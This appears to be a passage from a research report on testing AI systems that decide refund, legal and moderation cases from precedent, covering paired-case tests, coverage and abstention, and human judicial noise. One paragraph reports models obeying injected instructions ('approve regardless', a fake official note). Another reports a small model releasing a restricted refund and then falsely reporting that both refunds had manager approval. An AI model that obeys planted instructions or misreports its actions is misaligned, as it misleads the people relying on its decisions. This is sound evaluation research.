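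*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) proposes a stricter version, in which the tester replaces a statement in the reasoning with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the paper treats the statement as irrelevant. That doesn't follow when a verdict has two sufficient reasons. A customer who is over the time limit and also banned for cheating would get a denial whichever statement the tester reversed, yet both could be real reasons for it. As with precedents, the tester has to reverse both together before concluding that they are irrelevant.

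No leading model developer reports a comprehensive set of tests of whether written reasoning is faithful, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but measure them differently, while Google DeepMind has covered the subject in separate research but not systematically in its safety reports. A company that wants to rely on a model's explanations of refund decisions will therefore have to run such tests on its own cases.

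## Paired cases that should be decided alike or differently

Most of the tests so far keep the target case fixed and change the precedents. Paired-case tests instead change one detail of the target case and compare the two verdicts. The verdict should stay the same if the detail is irrelevant (an *invariance test*) and change if the detail is decisive (a *change test*).

Suppose Adams bought a game nine days ago, played it for 90 minutes and wants a refund, which the Steam policy promises. For the invariance test, we change the name to Novak. For the change test, we keep the name and add that Adams has a cheating ban on the game, which removes the right to a refund. (Raising the playing time to three hours would make a poor change test, because a customer over the limit can still get a refund on review.)

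| Invented system | Invariance pair: same verdict | Change pair: different verdicts | Change pair: both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies everyone | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Refunds only banned customers | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Applies the policy | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A system that denies everyone a refund passes the test on pairs that should be decided alike but fails the one on pairs that should be decided differently. A system that refunds only banned customers passes both tests but is always wrong, so a tester should also check that the verdict changes in the right direction.

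Real models can come close to giving everyone the same answer. In Chinese civil cases, the law that applies depends mainly on when the events took place, and a new Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, asked nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which provisions governed each case. On a scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.70 when the new Code applied and below 0.25 when the older law did. The two sets of cases were not matched pairs and may differ in other ways, but in most of the errors, the model cited the new Code where the older law governed. Yet every model correctly answered more than 80% of general questions about the rules on timing. A test with only new-law cases would have missed these errors.

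### Measuring both kinds of response

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, define a score for each test:

invariance = share of irrelevant changes after which the verdict stays the same

change alignment = share of decisive changes after which the verdict differs

In the criminal cases, irrelevant details include the defendant's wealth and the level of the court, while decisive ones include intent, the amount stolen and self-defence. GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 on change alignment but only 0.06 on invariance. The invariance score comes from edits designed to mislead, such as references to statutes that don't apply. Each prediction was also a set of statutes, so adding or dropping one probably counted as a change. Still, a model whose answers change this easily will often pass a change test for reasons unrelated to the decisive fact. The two scores are easier to compare when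 both kinds of edit are of similar size and apply to the same cases.

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, came closer to this. In one of their cases, an applicant with a credit score of 672 wants to refinance a mortgage, but the rules require 680. One version adds a vivid story of hardship, which the rules exclude. Another adds a neutral passage of about the same length, on a subject such as a botanical garden, so that the length of the prompt can't explain any difference. A third raises the credit score to 700, which should turn the denial into an approval.

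Across nine such cases and eight models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the hardship stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.4). Only 2.9% of the matched pairs had different verdicts, so the near-zero average does not hide many changes in opposite directions. The models handled decisive changes correctly 82.2% of the time. They were right at least 97% of the time in the financial and medical cases, which depend on numerical limits, but only about half the time in two academic cases that depended on whether a student's documentation was good enough. Decisions based on precedent are usually more like the academic cases, so the overall figure may overstate the models' accuracy on them.

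Irrelevant text has much more effect when it is an instruction. Seven of the eight models obeyed a line telling them to approve regardless. Sadhu and colleagues added a fake official note to human rights cases, directing the model to find a violation, and five models did so in 73% to 96% of cases. However, only 19% to 41% of those verdicts differed from the model's verdict on the same case without the note.

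### Similar cases and the measure of similarity

Real cases seldom differ in just one detail. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, give a more general condition for treating similar people similarly:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) measures how different two people are for the purpose of the decision, from 0 to 1. M(x) gives person x's chance of each outcome under the system, and D measures how far those chances differ between the two people. If the only outcomes are approval and denial, D can be the gap between their chances of approval. Two customers at a distance of 0.1 may then differ by at most ten percentage points in their chance of a refund.

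The condition limits how differently a system may treat people but never requires different treatment. Dwork and colleagues point out that a system that gives everyone the same chances always satisfies it. They therefore use it as a constraint and choose the system with the lowest expected loss among those that meet it. The condition also applies only to the chances of each verdict, so a system that flips a fair coin for every customer satisfies it even though it gives Adams and Novak different verdicts half the time.

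Sharp limits are also a problem for this condition. Suppose a system always refunds customers who have played for 119 minutes and never refunds those who have played for 121. Their chances of a refund differ by 1, so the condition fails unless the distance between them is also 1. Either the sharp limit is unfair, or the measure of distance has to include the two-hour rule.

The condition is only as good as its measure of similarity, which someone has to justify. Dwork and colleagues call this one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They want the measure to be public and open to revision, and expect that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) asks what "similar" means and mentions a human arbiter as an alternative. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*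 (2018) suggests having experts score a small sample of pairs, although a sample can't guarantee fair treatment for every pair.

A system that retrieves precedents already calculates the distance between embeddings, but that distance may be a poor guide to whether two cases should be decided alike. Adding one sentence about a cheating ban might barely change it, and rewriting the complaint in an angry tone might change it more, even if only the ban should affect the decision.

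### A correct precedent applied too widely

A judge that works from precedents can fail a change test by following an earlier decision and missing the fact that makes the new case different. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, isolated this failure in models small enough to run on one graphics processor. These models act as a last check on requests such as deleting files or paying refunds.

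Each model worked through a queue of ten items and could see its own earlier decisions. In the refund task, the seventh item was a refund above the model's approval limit with no manager's approval, so the model should have skipped it or asked the user. The researchers ran each queue in two versions that differed only in the third item. In the refund task, this was either an ordinary refund or a *look-alike*, which was also over the limit but had a manager's approval, so paying it was correct. The other two tasks worked the same way, with files under a legal hold and software packages still in use.

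The safe rate is the share of runs in which the model did not release the restricted item. It fell in all 13 models, including these five:

| Model | Safe rate after an ordinary item | Safe rate after a look-alike | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 94.5% | 47.1% | 47.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.0% | 69.8% | 29.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 76.6% | 22.9 |
| Granite-4.2-8B | 94.8% | 85.9% | 8.9 |
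| Seed-OSS-36B | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.3 |

The smallest drop, 0.3 points, amounts to four violations in 1,536 runs. Tian and colleagues report each model under the sampling settings that gave the largest effect, which makes the claim that all 13 are affected look stronger. Under the settings common to every model, Seed-OSS-36B and one other model had no violations in either version. The four larger drops in the table were all measured under the common settings.

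To find the cause, the researchers took runs in which the model had released the look-alike, replaced that decision in the history with a skip, and ran the seventh item again. The models became more likely to skip the restricted item too. The same edit to an ordinary item had only about a fifth of the effect, so a general tendency to repeat earlier actions can't explain most of the increase.

Writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested. This isn't much of a remedy, since a system that already had the status could block the refund itself. But the result suggests that the error arises when the model works out whether the restriction still applies to the item.

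In legal terms, the models failed to distinguish the second refund from the first. The manager's approval justified the first refund, and the second lacked it, so the earlier decision was no reason to pay. After paying both, Qwen3.5-9B reported "2 large refunds over $200 that had manager approval", although only one did. When the third item was an ordinary refund, the same model stopped at the same restricted refund and pointed out the missing approval. It could therefore detect that the approval was missing, but didn't use that fact after handling a similar refund that had approval.

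Closer resemblance made the error more common. Qwen3.5-4B paid the restricted $2,400 refund in 14% of runs after a look-alike of $210 and in 56% after one of $2,150. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that recorded outcomes matter most when the precedents are near-copies of the target.

In another of their results, correctly recorded approvals of near-copies made the model less likely to approve the target, which seems to suggest the opposite. The difference may be because their model had a written policy to compare the facts against, whereas the prompts in Tian and colleagues' tasks did not state the rule. That can't be the whole explanation, because restating the rule removed less of the effect than stating each item's status did. The models and the form of the precedents also differed.

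Most of these runs had the models' thinking mode switched off. In a separate customer-service test with thinking on, four models still broke a rule more often after a correct decision in a case that looked similar. Violations rose from 18 to 237 in 384 runs for Nemotron-3.5, but only from 2 to 19 in 768 runs for Qwen3.5-9B. The study doesn't show whether the strongest current models make the same mistake.

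Pairs are also useful for training. The researchers trained 11 of the models on the decisions of a less affected model, using queues that contained both a restricted item and a released look-alike. Safe rates rose to nearly 100%, and the models still released look-alikes at least as often as before, so they hadn't just learned to refuse. Training Granite on queues without the look-alike lowered its safe rate from 82% to 42%.

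### Finding the distinctions that matter

In those queues, one missing approval decided the outcome. But most cases differ from a precedent in several ways, and lawyers argue over which differences justify a different outcome. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2026) uses the CATO factors for trade secret disputes to turn this argument into three tasks whose answers a program can compute.

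The first task is to list the distinctions. A factor is a distinction if it helped the precedent's winner and is missing from the new case, or if it helps the precedent's loser and appears only in the new case. If there are no distinctions, the precedent forces the outcome under the result model.

The second task is to judge the role of one distinction. The researchers used a hierarchy in which factors support broader concerns, such as whether the defendant had notice that the information was confidential. A lawyer can *emphasize* a distinction if the other case has nothing that supports the same concern, and can *downplay* it if something else in the other case supports that concern. The third task is to find every *significant* distinction, meaning one that a lawyer can emphasize and the opponent can't downplay.

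In the paper's example, a company that took no security measures lost to a former employee. A second company also took none and waived confidentiality, but its former employee knew that the information was confidential. This knowledge distinguishes the second case from the precedent because it helps the company. The distinction is significant because nothing in the precedent showed that the first employee had notice. The waiver is not a distinction, because it only strengthens the employee's side, which won the first case.

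The table shows the share of correct answers on 253 generated problems per task.

| Model | List the distinctions | Judge the role of one | Find all significant ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.1% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 100% | 78.7% | 34.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.1% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, not thinking | 100% | 30.0% | 0.0% |

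The third task is harder partly because an answer counts only if the whole list is right. If a problem has four distinctions and a model judges each correctly 65% of the time, it will get all four right only 18% of the time, which is not far above Gemini 2.5 Flash's score. But the same calculation predicts 72% for GPT-5, and about 50% even with eight distinctions, the most these problems allow. GPT-5 scored 23%, which suggests that doing the whole analysis at once is itself difficult, unless the problems generated for the third task were also harder in other ways.

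These models date from 2025. Newer ones may well do much better, but nobody seems to have published their results on this test. The test gives the models a list of factors and fixed rules for comparing them, and the program that produced the answer key applies those rules without error. A practical system could use a language model to identify the factors and leave the comparison to such a program. That would still leave open whether the hierarchy gives each distinction the weight that a court would.

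### Choosing and checking the pairs

Before a paired test can begin, someone has to decide which differences between the cases are relevant. A written policy is the obvious authority where it settles the question, but policies change. *Case as Judge* (2026), for example, used a policy revision to test the CaseLaw moderation system. After such a revision, two cases that used to call for the same verdict may now call for different ones, so testers need to recheck their pairs.

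Where the policy doesn't specify which differences matter, human decisions can show which ones do. Caputo discusses sets of cases that are identical except for a person's age. If people decide the case differently once the person is an adult rather than a minor, that age marks a relevant distinction. A refund team could do the same with a series of requests that differ only in hours played.

Details that look irrelevant may contain evidence. Chun and Elkins note that a story of hardship might suggest that a borrower is financially unstable. When they extended their study to immigration, they left out rules that allow many waivers, because a moving story could legitimately affect those decisions. Steam's review of late requests raises the same problem, since a hospital stay might be a good reason for missing the deadline.

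Zhang and Ashley generated trade secret passages whose details vary widely while the relevant fact stays the same. One passage describes a genetics company's supplier network and another a formula for industrial chemicals, but both secrets sit on a shared drive with no access controls, so both passages express the factor "no security measures". Much smaller differences can be decisive. For example, CATO has separate factors for information that someone could learn by reverse engineering and information that the defendant actually did learn that way.

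Faulty pairs lower a good judge's score. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers altered chatbot responses to health questions so that the verdict on a given criterion should reverse. The judge reversed it in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. The paper acknowledges that badly constructed responses or ambiguous criteria may be part of the cause. But a perfect judge would score this low only if about 62% of the pairs were faulty, so the judge's own errors probably explain much of the result.

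To catch faulty pairs, reviewers should judge each case separately, without seeing its partner or knowing which test it belongs to. Seeing the two side by side would draw attention to the edit and suggest that it matters. The tester then keeps an invariance pair if the reviewers agree on the same verdict for both cases, and a change pair if they agree on opposite verdicts. Chun and Elkins checked their right answers independently and agreed on all of them. Tian and colleagues relied on two language models, one of which was among the 13 they tested, so a human check of a sample would have been useful. The model under test should also judge each case several times, because its verdict can vary between runs.

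This procedure discards the close calls, which are the cases where precedents matter most. *A fortiori* reasoning makes it possible to test models on close calls without knowing the right verdict. For example, a tester can write two more versions of the Steam request with three hours of play, one with two and a half hours and one with four. Reviewers may disagree about all three, but a model should not approve the four-hour request more often than the two-and-a-half-hour one, because more play time makes the claim weaker.

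## Coverage of new situations

Paired cases test a system on differences that someone thought to write down. Real requests bring others, and the case base may hold nothing that helps with them. Coverage measures how many requests the case base can decide, but "can decide" has at least three meanings:

- A *near match* exists, meaning that some past case is similar enough to the target.
- The *right outcome is available*, meaning that at least one retrieved case has the outcome the target should get. The oracle line in Chen and Zhang's study measured this.
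- The precedents *settle the verdict*, meaning that they force one outcome and not the other. A complete case base does this for every possible case.

Suppose the Steam case base contains one past complaint about a missing co-op mode, from a customer who had owned the game for eight days and played it for three and a half hours, and whose request was denied. Our customer, with nine days and three hours, is a very close match. But the denial doesn't require another denial, because our customer has played less. An approval wouldn't have settled the matter either, because our customer has owned the game for a day longer. The denial does settle the case of a customer with 400 days and 300 hours, although that case is much less similar to the precedent, because both numbers are higher.

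If the search returns one approval and one denial, one of them must have the right outcome, but the decider still has to work out which. A near match is the easiest of the three kinds of coverage to measure because it requires only a distance. A team that reports coverage should state which kind it measured.

### Which past cases provide the coverage

Case-based reasoning systems are older programs that solve a new problem by adapting the solution to a stored one. *Remembering To Forget* (Smyth and Keane, 1995) models the *competence* of such a system, meaning the range of problems it can solve, using two definitions. The *coverage set* of a case is the set of problems that the case can solve. The *reachability set* of a problem is the set of cases that can solve it. Nobody can list every future problem, so the model uses the stored cases as stand-ins.

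In this example, five past denials differ only in hours played (2.5, 3, 3.5, 20 and 120), and one case solves another if they are within half an hour of each other. The three-hour case solves itself and both its neighbours. Each neighbour solves only itself and the three-hour case, so it is *auxiliary*, meaning that another case covers everything it covers and more. The 20-hour and 120-hour cases are *pivotal* because no other case can solve them. Deleting the two auxiliary cases would leave all five problems solvable.

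Smyth and Keane's policy deletes auxiliary cases first and pivotal ones last. They tested it on a property valuation system whose 50 cases could solve all 160 test problems, though only 27 of those cases were necessary. The system then stored new cases as it worked, up to a limit of 75, after which it had to delete one case for each it added. Under their policy, it could still solve all 160 problems at the end. Random deletion reduced its competence to 86% of the original level, and a policy that kept the cases that saved the most time reduced it to 80%.

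Smyth and McKenna (2000), in *An Efficient and Effective Procedure for Updating a Competence Model*, find a small sufficient set by repeatedly choosing the case with the largest coverage set and setting aside everything it covers. They also measure how much each case contributes:

relative coverage of case c = sum, over each problem that c solves, of 1 ÷ (number of cases that solve that problem)

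The three-hour denial scores 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/2, or about 1.33. The 20-hour denial scores 1, and the 2.5-hour denial scores 0.83.

The weak point is the use of stored cases as stand-ins for future problems, which Smyth and Keane acknowledge works only if the cases represent those problems well. A new customer who played for two hours and ten minutes is within half an hour of the 2.5-hour case but not of the three-hour one, so deleting the "redundant" 2.5-hour case would create a gap. Because every stored case also solves itself, the case base always appears to cover all the stand-ins. To find where it needs new precedents, a team should instead compute reachability sets for recent requests. A request with 60 hours of play would have an empty set, and a request with only one case in its set depends entirely on that case being right.

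*Remembering to Add* describes how to choose which cases to add, rather than which to delete. Leake and Wilson define competence as the fraction of problems in the whole problem space that the system solves correctly. This measure is closer to what a refund team wants to know, but it requires a representative sample of requests with known answers.

The meaning of "solves" matters even more. In their experiments, Smyth and McKenna counted a problem as solved if its similarity to the retrieved case exceeded a threshold, which measures only near matches. If "solves" instead means "forces the recorded outcome", the 2.5-hour denial is the only landmark, and it solves all five cases because everyone else played for longer. The similarity rule marked that case for deletion. For binding precedents, a team should therefore find the landmarks before deleting any cases based on similarity.

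### Building a case repository

Recent requests reveal only the gaps that have already come up. To prepare for others, someone has to invent situations. Feng and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Case Repositories* and tried much of it on requests to a chatbot for legal advice.

They started with 33 *seed cases* from the Reddit community r/legaladvice, existing case studies and case law. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data and runs ads asks what its legal strategy should include.

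In six online workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of reply would be appropriate: a content warning, a refusal, a general answer, a specific answer with facts, or a follow-up question. The purpose was to learn which facts their choices depended on. In a case about a game company, these facts included where the company operates, whether minors play, what data it collects, whether its advertisers also collect data, and how its terms of service are worded.

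GPT-4 then rewrote seed cases, varying one dimension at a time. For the advertisers, it produced three versions, in which they collect no data, collect data but don't share it with the company, or collect data and share it.

In the last step, public judgment, crowd workers rate how appropriate each kind of reply is and how likely it is to harm them or others who ask the same question. They can also edit the cases, since a case that lacks key details makes a poor precedent. A finished entry contains the case and the judgments about which replies are acceptable. Feng and colleagues described this step but reported no ratings, and they were still looking for a way to tell when they had enough ratings.

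With five dimensions of three values each, changing one dimension at a time gives 11 versions of a case, including the original, out of 243 possible combinations. A repository built this way could easily miss a gap that appears only when minors play *and* advertisers share data, a dimension that no expert raised, or a problem that people don't post about on Reddit. The University of Washington team acknowledges on the project's web page that some generated cases are confusing because the dimension doesn't suit the seed. The repository also contains no information about how often each situation arises, so the share of generated cases that can be decided from it is not an estimate of the share of real ones.

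Later work by members of the group has mostly used cases to improve written rules rather than as precedents to retrieve. In *PolicyCraft* (2024), communities revise their policies by discussing and voting on cases. *PolicyPad* (Feng, Cheong and colleagues, 2025) is a shared editor in which groups draft a policy for a language model and try out the resulting behaviour as they write.

### Generating cases that expose gaps

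Varying a seed case explores new situations fairly evenly, while other methods look specifically for cases that cause problems. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) prompts a model to write cases that comply with one policy and, if possible, violate another. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) generates cases for communities that design their own chatbots on Discord, a messaging platform. One model looks for a phrase in the bot's instructions that is ambiguous, too narrow or likely to have unintended effects on the community. A second model writes a message that should expose the problem. The bot replies, and a third model keeps the case only if the reply shows the problem.

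Kuo and colleagues asked 90 people with experience of online communities to compare five of these cases with five ordinary test cases for the same instructions. Most said that the targeted set revealed more ways to improve the instructions, and they rated its coverage of problems higher. These ratings are impressions, though, and they miss any problem that neither set revealed.

Disagreement between models can also point to gaps. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) used a list of 3,307 values to generate 300,000 scenarios. In more than 70,000 of them, behaviour diverged substantially across most of the models, and the study linked high disagreement to problems in OpenAI's Model Spec. The researchers designed the scenarios to strain the written rules, so the results do not show how often the rules fail to settle ordinary requests.

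### Comparing two readings over every case

Generated cases are still only a sample. If a rule is in logical form, a program can check every possible case. Suppose two employees read an invented refund rule differently:

- Reading A: refund if the request is within 14 days and under two hours of play, or if an update removed a paid feature.
- Reading B: refund if the request is within 14 days, and either play is under two hours or an update removed a paid feature.

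Both readings use the same three conditions, which allow eight combinations. They differ on two of these. In both, an update removed a feature and more than 14 days have passed, and only the hours of play vary.

*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) automated this comparison. Nine language models each turned ten provisions of EU law into trees of yes-or-no conditions. Another model call matched conditions with the same meaning, and a logic solver then listed every minimal pattern of facts on which two trees gave different verdicts.

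Of the 360 pairs of trees, 304 had enough in common for a useful comparison, and roughly half of those never diverged. The amount of overlap between two trees was almost unrelated to the number of patterns on which they diverged (rank correlation of 0.09). Even among the quarter of pairs that overlapped most, 58% diverged on at least one pattern, and some diverged on very many. This can happen because, as in the small example above, moving one bracket can change verdicts without changing any condition.

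Some of the divergences reflected real legal questions. Eight models split four to four on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits a system, sold to police, that infers people's race from their faces. The split came from an exception whose wording legal commentators also dispute. Another divergence arose because one model mistakenly required both of two conditions when either was enough.

The method cannot find an error that both readings share, and Vernie and Grabmair could check that the matching of conditions was consistent but not that it was correct. The number of patterns is also a poor guide to practical importance, because one pattern might occur every day while a thousand others never occur.

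### When to decline

A system that meets a gap can abstain and pass the case to a person. It needs some signal to tell it when:

| Signal | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| No past case is within a set distance | Requests unlike anything on file | Near matches that don't settle the verdict |
| The nearest precedents have split outcomes | Conflicts and close calls | Precedents that all agree but don't apply |
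| The model reports that nothing applies | Differences in facts that the distance ignores | Gaps that the model doesn't recognise |

The CaseLaw moderation system uses the first. The three Steam denials would pass the second easily, because they are unanimous.

Abstaining more often should reduce the error rate among the cases the system answers. Say a system decides 100 requests and gets 20 wrong. It makes two of those errors on the 40 requests closest to a precedent, six on the next 30 and 12 on the most distant 30. Answering everything gives an error rate of 20%, answering only the closest 70 gives 11%, and answering only the closest 40 gives 5%. If errors were spread evenly over all distances, abstaining on the most distant requests would reduce the number of answers but not the error rate.

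*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) measured this trade-off with CaseHOLD, the five-option test of what a cited precedent held. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case. Every question also had a sixth option stating that none of the holdings applies. Some of the models tested were decision models such as Jev, which return a probability for each option. The last two columns below are calculated from Demir's figures.

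| Model | Picks a holding when none is right | Abstains when the right one is listed | Share of questions answered | Errors among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 30.1% | 26.2% | 60% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% | 78% | 24% |
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 41.0% | 9.5% | 75% | 27% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 56.5% | 1.8% | 85% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% | 92% | 45% |
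| GPT-4o mini | 85.6% | 2.1% | 94% | 52% |

Jev chose a holding least often when the right one was missing, but 30% of all the holdings it chose were wrong. Jev is less accurate at choosing between holdings, so its error rate was no better than that of pplx-decider, which answered many more questions. A low rate of wrong picks when the right holding is missing is therefore not enough to show that a system's answers are safe to use. The last two columns also depend on how often the right holding is missing, which was 31% of the time here and could be very different in practice.

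Users can choose how cautious a decision model is by setting a threshold on its probabilities. Without a threshold, pplx-decider recognised 43.5% of the questions that had no correct holding and wrongly abstained on 1.8% of the others. With one threshold, it recognised 57.7% and wrongly abstained on 4.2%.

Demir also tried accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider agreed. On the questions set aside for this test, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4%, while unnecessary reviews, in which a person had to check a question although the right holding was listed, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the relative cost k of a wrong citation:

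cost = k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

The two policies are equally good when k is about 1.08. If a wrong citation is even 10% worse than an unnecessary review, requiring agreement is the better policy. In a court filing, a wrong citation is surely much worse. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of k, so a refund team would have to set its own.

### Do models recognise a gap?

Precedents often cover only part of a question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports a pilot that used three-part questions and reference material covering one, two or all three parts. One question asked whether a visa applicant must pay the UK's health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether the family is covered. Some of the material made it easy to infer an answer that the material did not contain.

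Without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts that the material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover something reduced these rates to 0% and 6%. With that sentence, Llama 3.1 8B also withheld answers to 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

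The errors that remained were harder to spot. Both models sometimes overstated the material, for example by turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "no". A model that works from precedents could do the same by treating one denial on particular facts as a general rule. The measured error rate depended on the judge. With the instruction in place, Haiku 4.5 found added claims in 2% and 8% of the covered parts, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 17% and 19% for the same answers. The pilot had only 30 cases, all by one author, so the large effect of the instruction is more reliable than the smaller differences.

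One sentence nearly solved the problem here, while most of Demir's models picked a wrong holding despite having an explicit "none" option. The results probably differ because Mohammadi's material lacked the answer, whereas Demir's questions offered a plausible substitute. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) supports this explanation. In its tests of small models, as Mohammadi summarises them, an instruction to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. A search for precedents nearly always returns something that looks relevant, so Demir's results are probably the better guide to precedent-based systems.

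A model can also recognise a gap and fail to act on it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that models often detect that a question lacks necessary information and answer it anyway. Training with reinforcement learning improved both detection and abstention, but abstention still clearly lagged behind detection. One possible remedy is to ask in a separate step whether any retrieved case applies, and to have ordinary software stop the process if the answer is no.

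A team can test its own system by taking requests that precedents settle, removing all those precedents, and letting the search return the next closest cases. For our Steam customer, these might be the currency purchase and the cheating ban. The system should respond that no precedent applies. The team should also run the same requests with the precedents in place, since otherwise a system that always abstains would get a perfect score.

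### When the cases change

Coverage can fall even when the case base stays the same, because new kinds of requests arrive. If Steam started renting games by the month, complaints about rentals would have no proper precedent. But a complaint about a missing co-op mode in a rented game would closely resemble complaints already in the case base, so it might pass a distance threshold. To detect falling coverage, a team can track the monthly share of requests with no near match and have people decide a random sample of the answered requests again. A rise in the unmatched share or in the number of overturned verdicts would be a warning.

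The competence model can make outdated precedents harder to remove. If an old denial is the only case of its kind, the model classifies it as pivotal and deletes it last, even if the policy behind it no longer exists, so someone has to check separately whether each precedent still applies.

When a policy changes, comparing the old rule with the new one shows which precedents to check. Vernie and Grabmair suggest using their method this way for amended statutes. If a store moved from Reading B to Reading A, it would need to reconsider only the past requests in which an update removed a feature and more than 14 days had passed. The old outcomes may still matter, because an earlier rule can continue to govern earlier events, as it does under China's Civil Code. Recording the dates between which a precedent applies is therefore safer than deleting it.

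New kinds of case need new precedents. Feng and colleagues intended their process to be repeated, adding queries with no close precedent to the repository as new cases. In a working system, people would decide the requests on which the system abstains, and those decisions would fill the gaps. But this fills only the gaps that the system detects. The random sample of answered requests is also needed here, because it can uncover requests that the system answered without a close precedent.

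## How consistent human judges are with precedent

A system that abstains usually passes the case to a person, and most of the tests so far treat human verdicts as the standard. But people also decide similar cases differently. We need to know how much they vary to tell whether an AI system that changes 10% of its verdicts is more or less consistent than the people it replaces.

### Three sources of noise

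In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the word *noise* for unwanted variation between judgments of the same case, and divide it into three parts. Suppose two employees, Rossi and Lopez, review late refund requests:

- *Level noise* is a difference in average severity. Rossi approves 70% of requests and Lopez approves 30%.
- *Pattern noise* is a difference in response to particular cases. Both approve half of all requests, but Rossi is lenient with customers who lost a feature and Lopez with customers who were ill.
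- *Occasion noise* is a difference between one judge's decisions at different times. Rossi approves a request on Monday that she would have denied on Friday. In a language model, this is repeat variation.

If each part is a standard deviation, the squares add up:

total noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

An agreement coefficient reflects the total but can't separate the parts. Separating them takes a *noise audit*, in which many judges decide the same cases. Such audits are rare, partly because judges dislike them. *The Judge Variable* (2025) reports that recruiting judges has proven impractical because they tend to be offended by the suggestion that they are inconsistent.

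In a successful audit published in 1981, 208 US federal judges proposed sentences for 16 fictional defendants. Kahneman and his co-authors report that the average sentence was 7.0 years and that two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.8 years on average. Level noise (differences in judges' average severity) and pattern noise (disagreement about which defendants deserved longer sentences) were each about 2.4 years. The two add as squares, so total noise was 3.4 years, and making every judge equally severe on average would have removed only about 30% of it. Each judge saw each case once, so the pattern noise figure includes any occasion noise.

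Occasion noise is harder to measure in people than in models, since a judge shown the same case twice may remember it. The best-known evidence is a study of parole rulings cited in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026). In that study, the share of favourable rulings fell steadily over each session and rebounded after meal breaks. Critics pointed out that the order of cases wasn't random, and that prisoners without a lawyer tended to come last before a break. Some of the decline may therefore be due to differences between the cases rather than the judges' fatigue.

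### What random assignment reveals

Researchers can also study consistency without recruiting judges, by looking at courts that assign cases at random. With enough cases, each judge in a court gets a similar mix of strong and weak claims, even on factors that nobody recorded, so a large difference in approval rates must come mainly from the judges.

Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag used this reasoning in *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of US asylum decisions. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another granted it to 88%.

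If the two judges had comparable cases, these rates limit how often they could have agreed. For approval rates p and q:

smallest possible share of cases decided differently = |p − q|

largest possible share = the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q

The two Miami judges would have disagreed on between 83% and 93% of the applicants. But they were the two most extreme judges on a large court, so most pairs would disagree much less, and chance may have widened the gap between them.

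The same formulas show that comparing judges' approval rates under random assignment detects level noise but can miss pattern noise completely. Two judges who each approve half of their cases might agree on every case or on none. The comparison also can't show which judge is right. *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging Around the World?* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) describes inconsistency of this kind as a lower bound on legal indeterminacy and judicial error combined.

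The asylum study also doesn't show whether the judges used precedent, because both had the same precedents available. Researchers would have to vary the available precedents to find out.

### The war crimes appeal

*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) did this with US federal judges. Each judge had up to 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant was the most senior officer in a neighbouring country's army. He had supplied ammunition, fuel and officers' salaries to an armed group in Bosnia, knowing that it was committing war crimes. The trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting those crimes.

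The appeal turned on one legal question, which was whether aiding and abetting requires support "specifically directed" at the crimes. Both sides agreed that his support was not. The experimenters varied two things at random:

- The precedent was an earlier decision of the same court that either required specific direction, which favoured reversing the conviction, or rejected the requirement, which favoured affirming it.
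- The defendant was either a Croat who expressed deep regret and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb nationalist who said he was sorry only that too few of his country's enemies had died. Neither description bears on guilt.

The study's *Online Appendix* lists 32 verdicts, but later papers report 31 judges. The table shows how many judges affirmed the conviction.

| | Precedent favours reversing | Precedent favours affirming |
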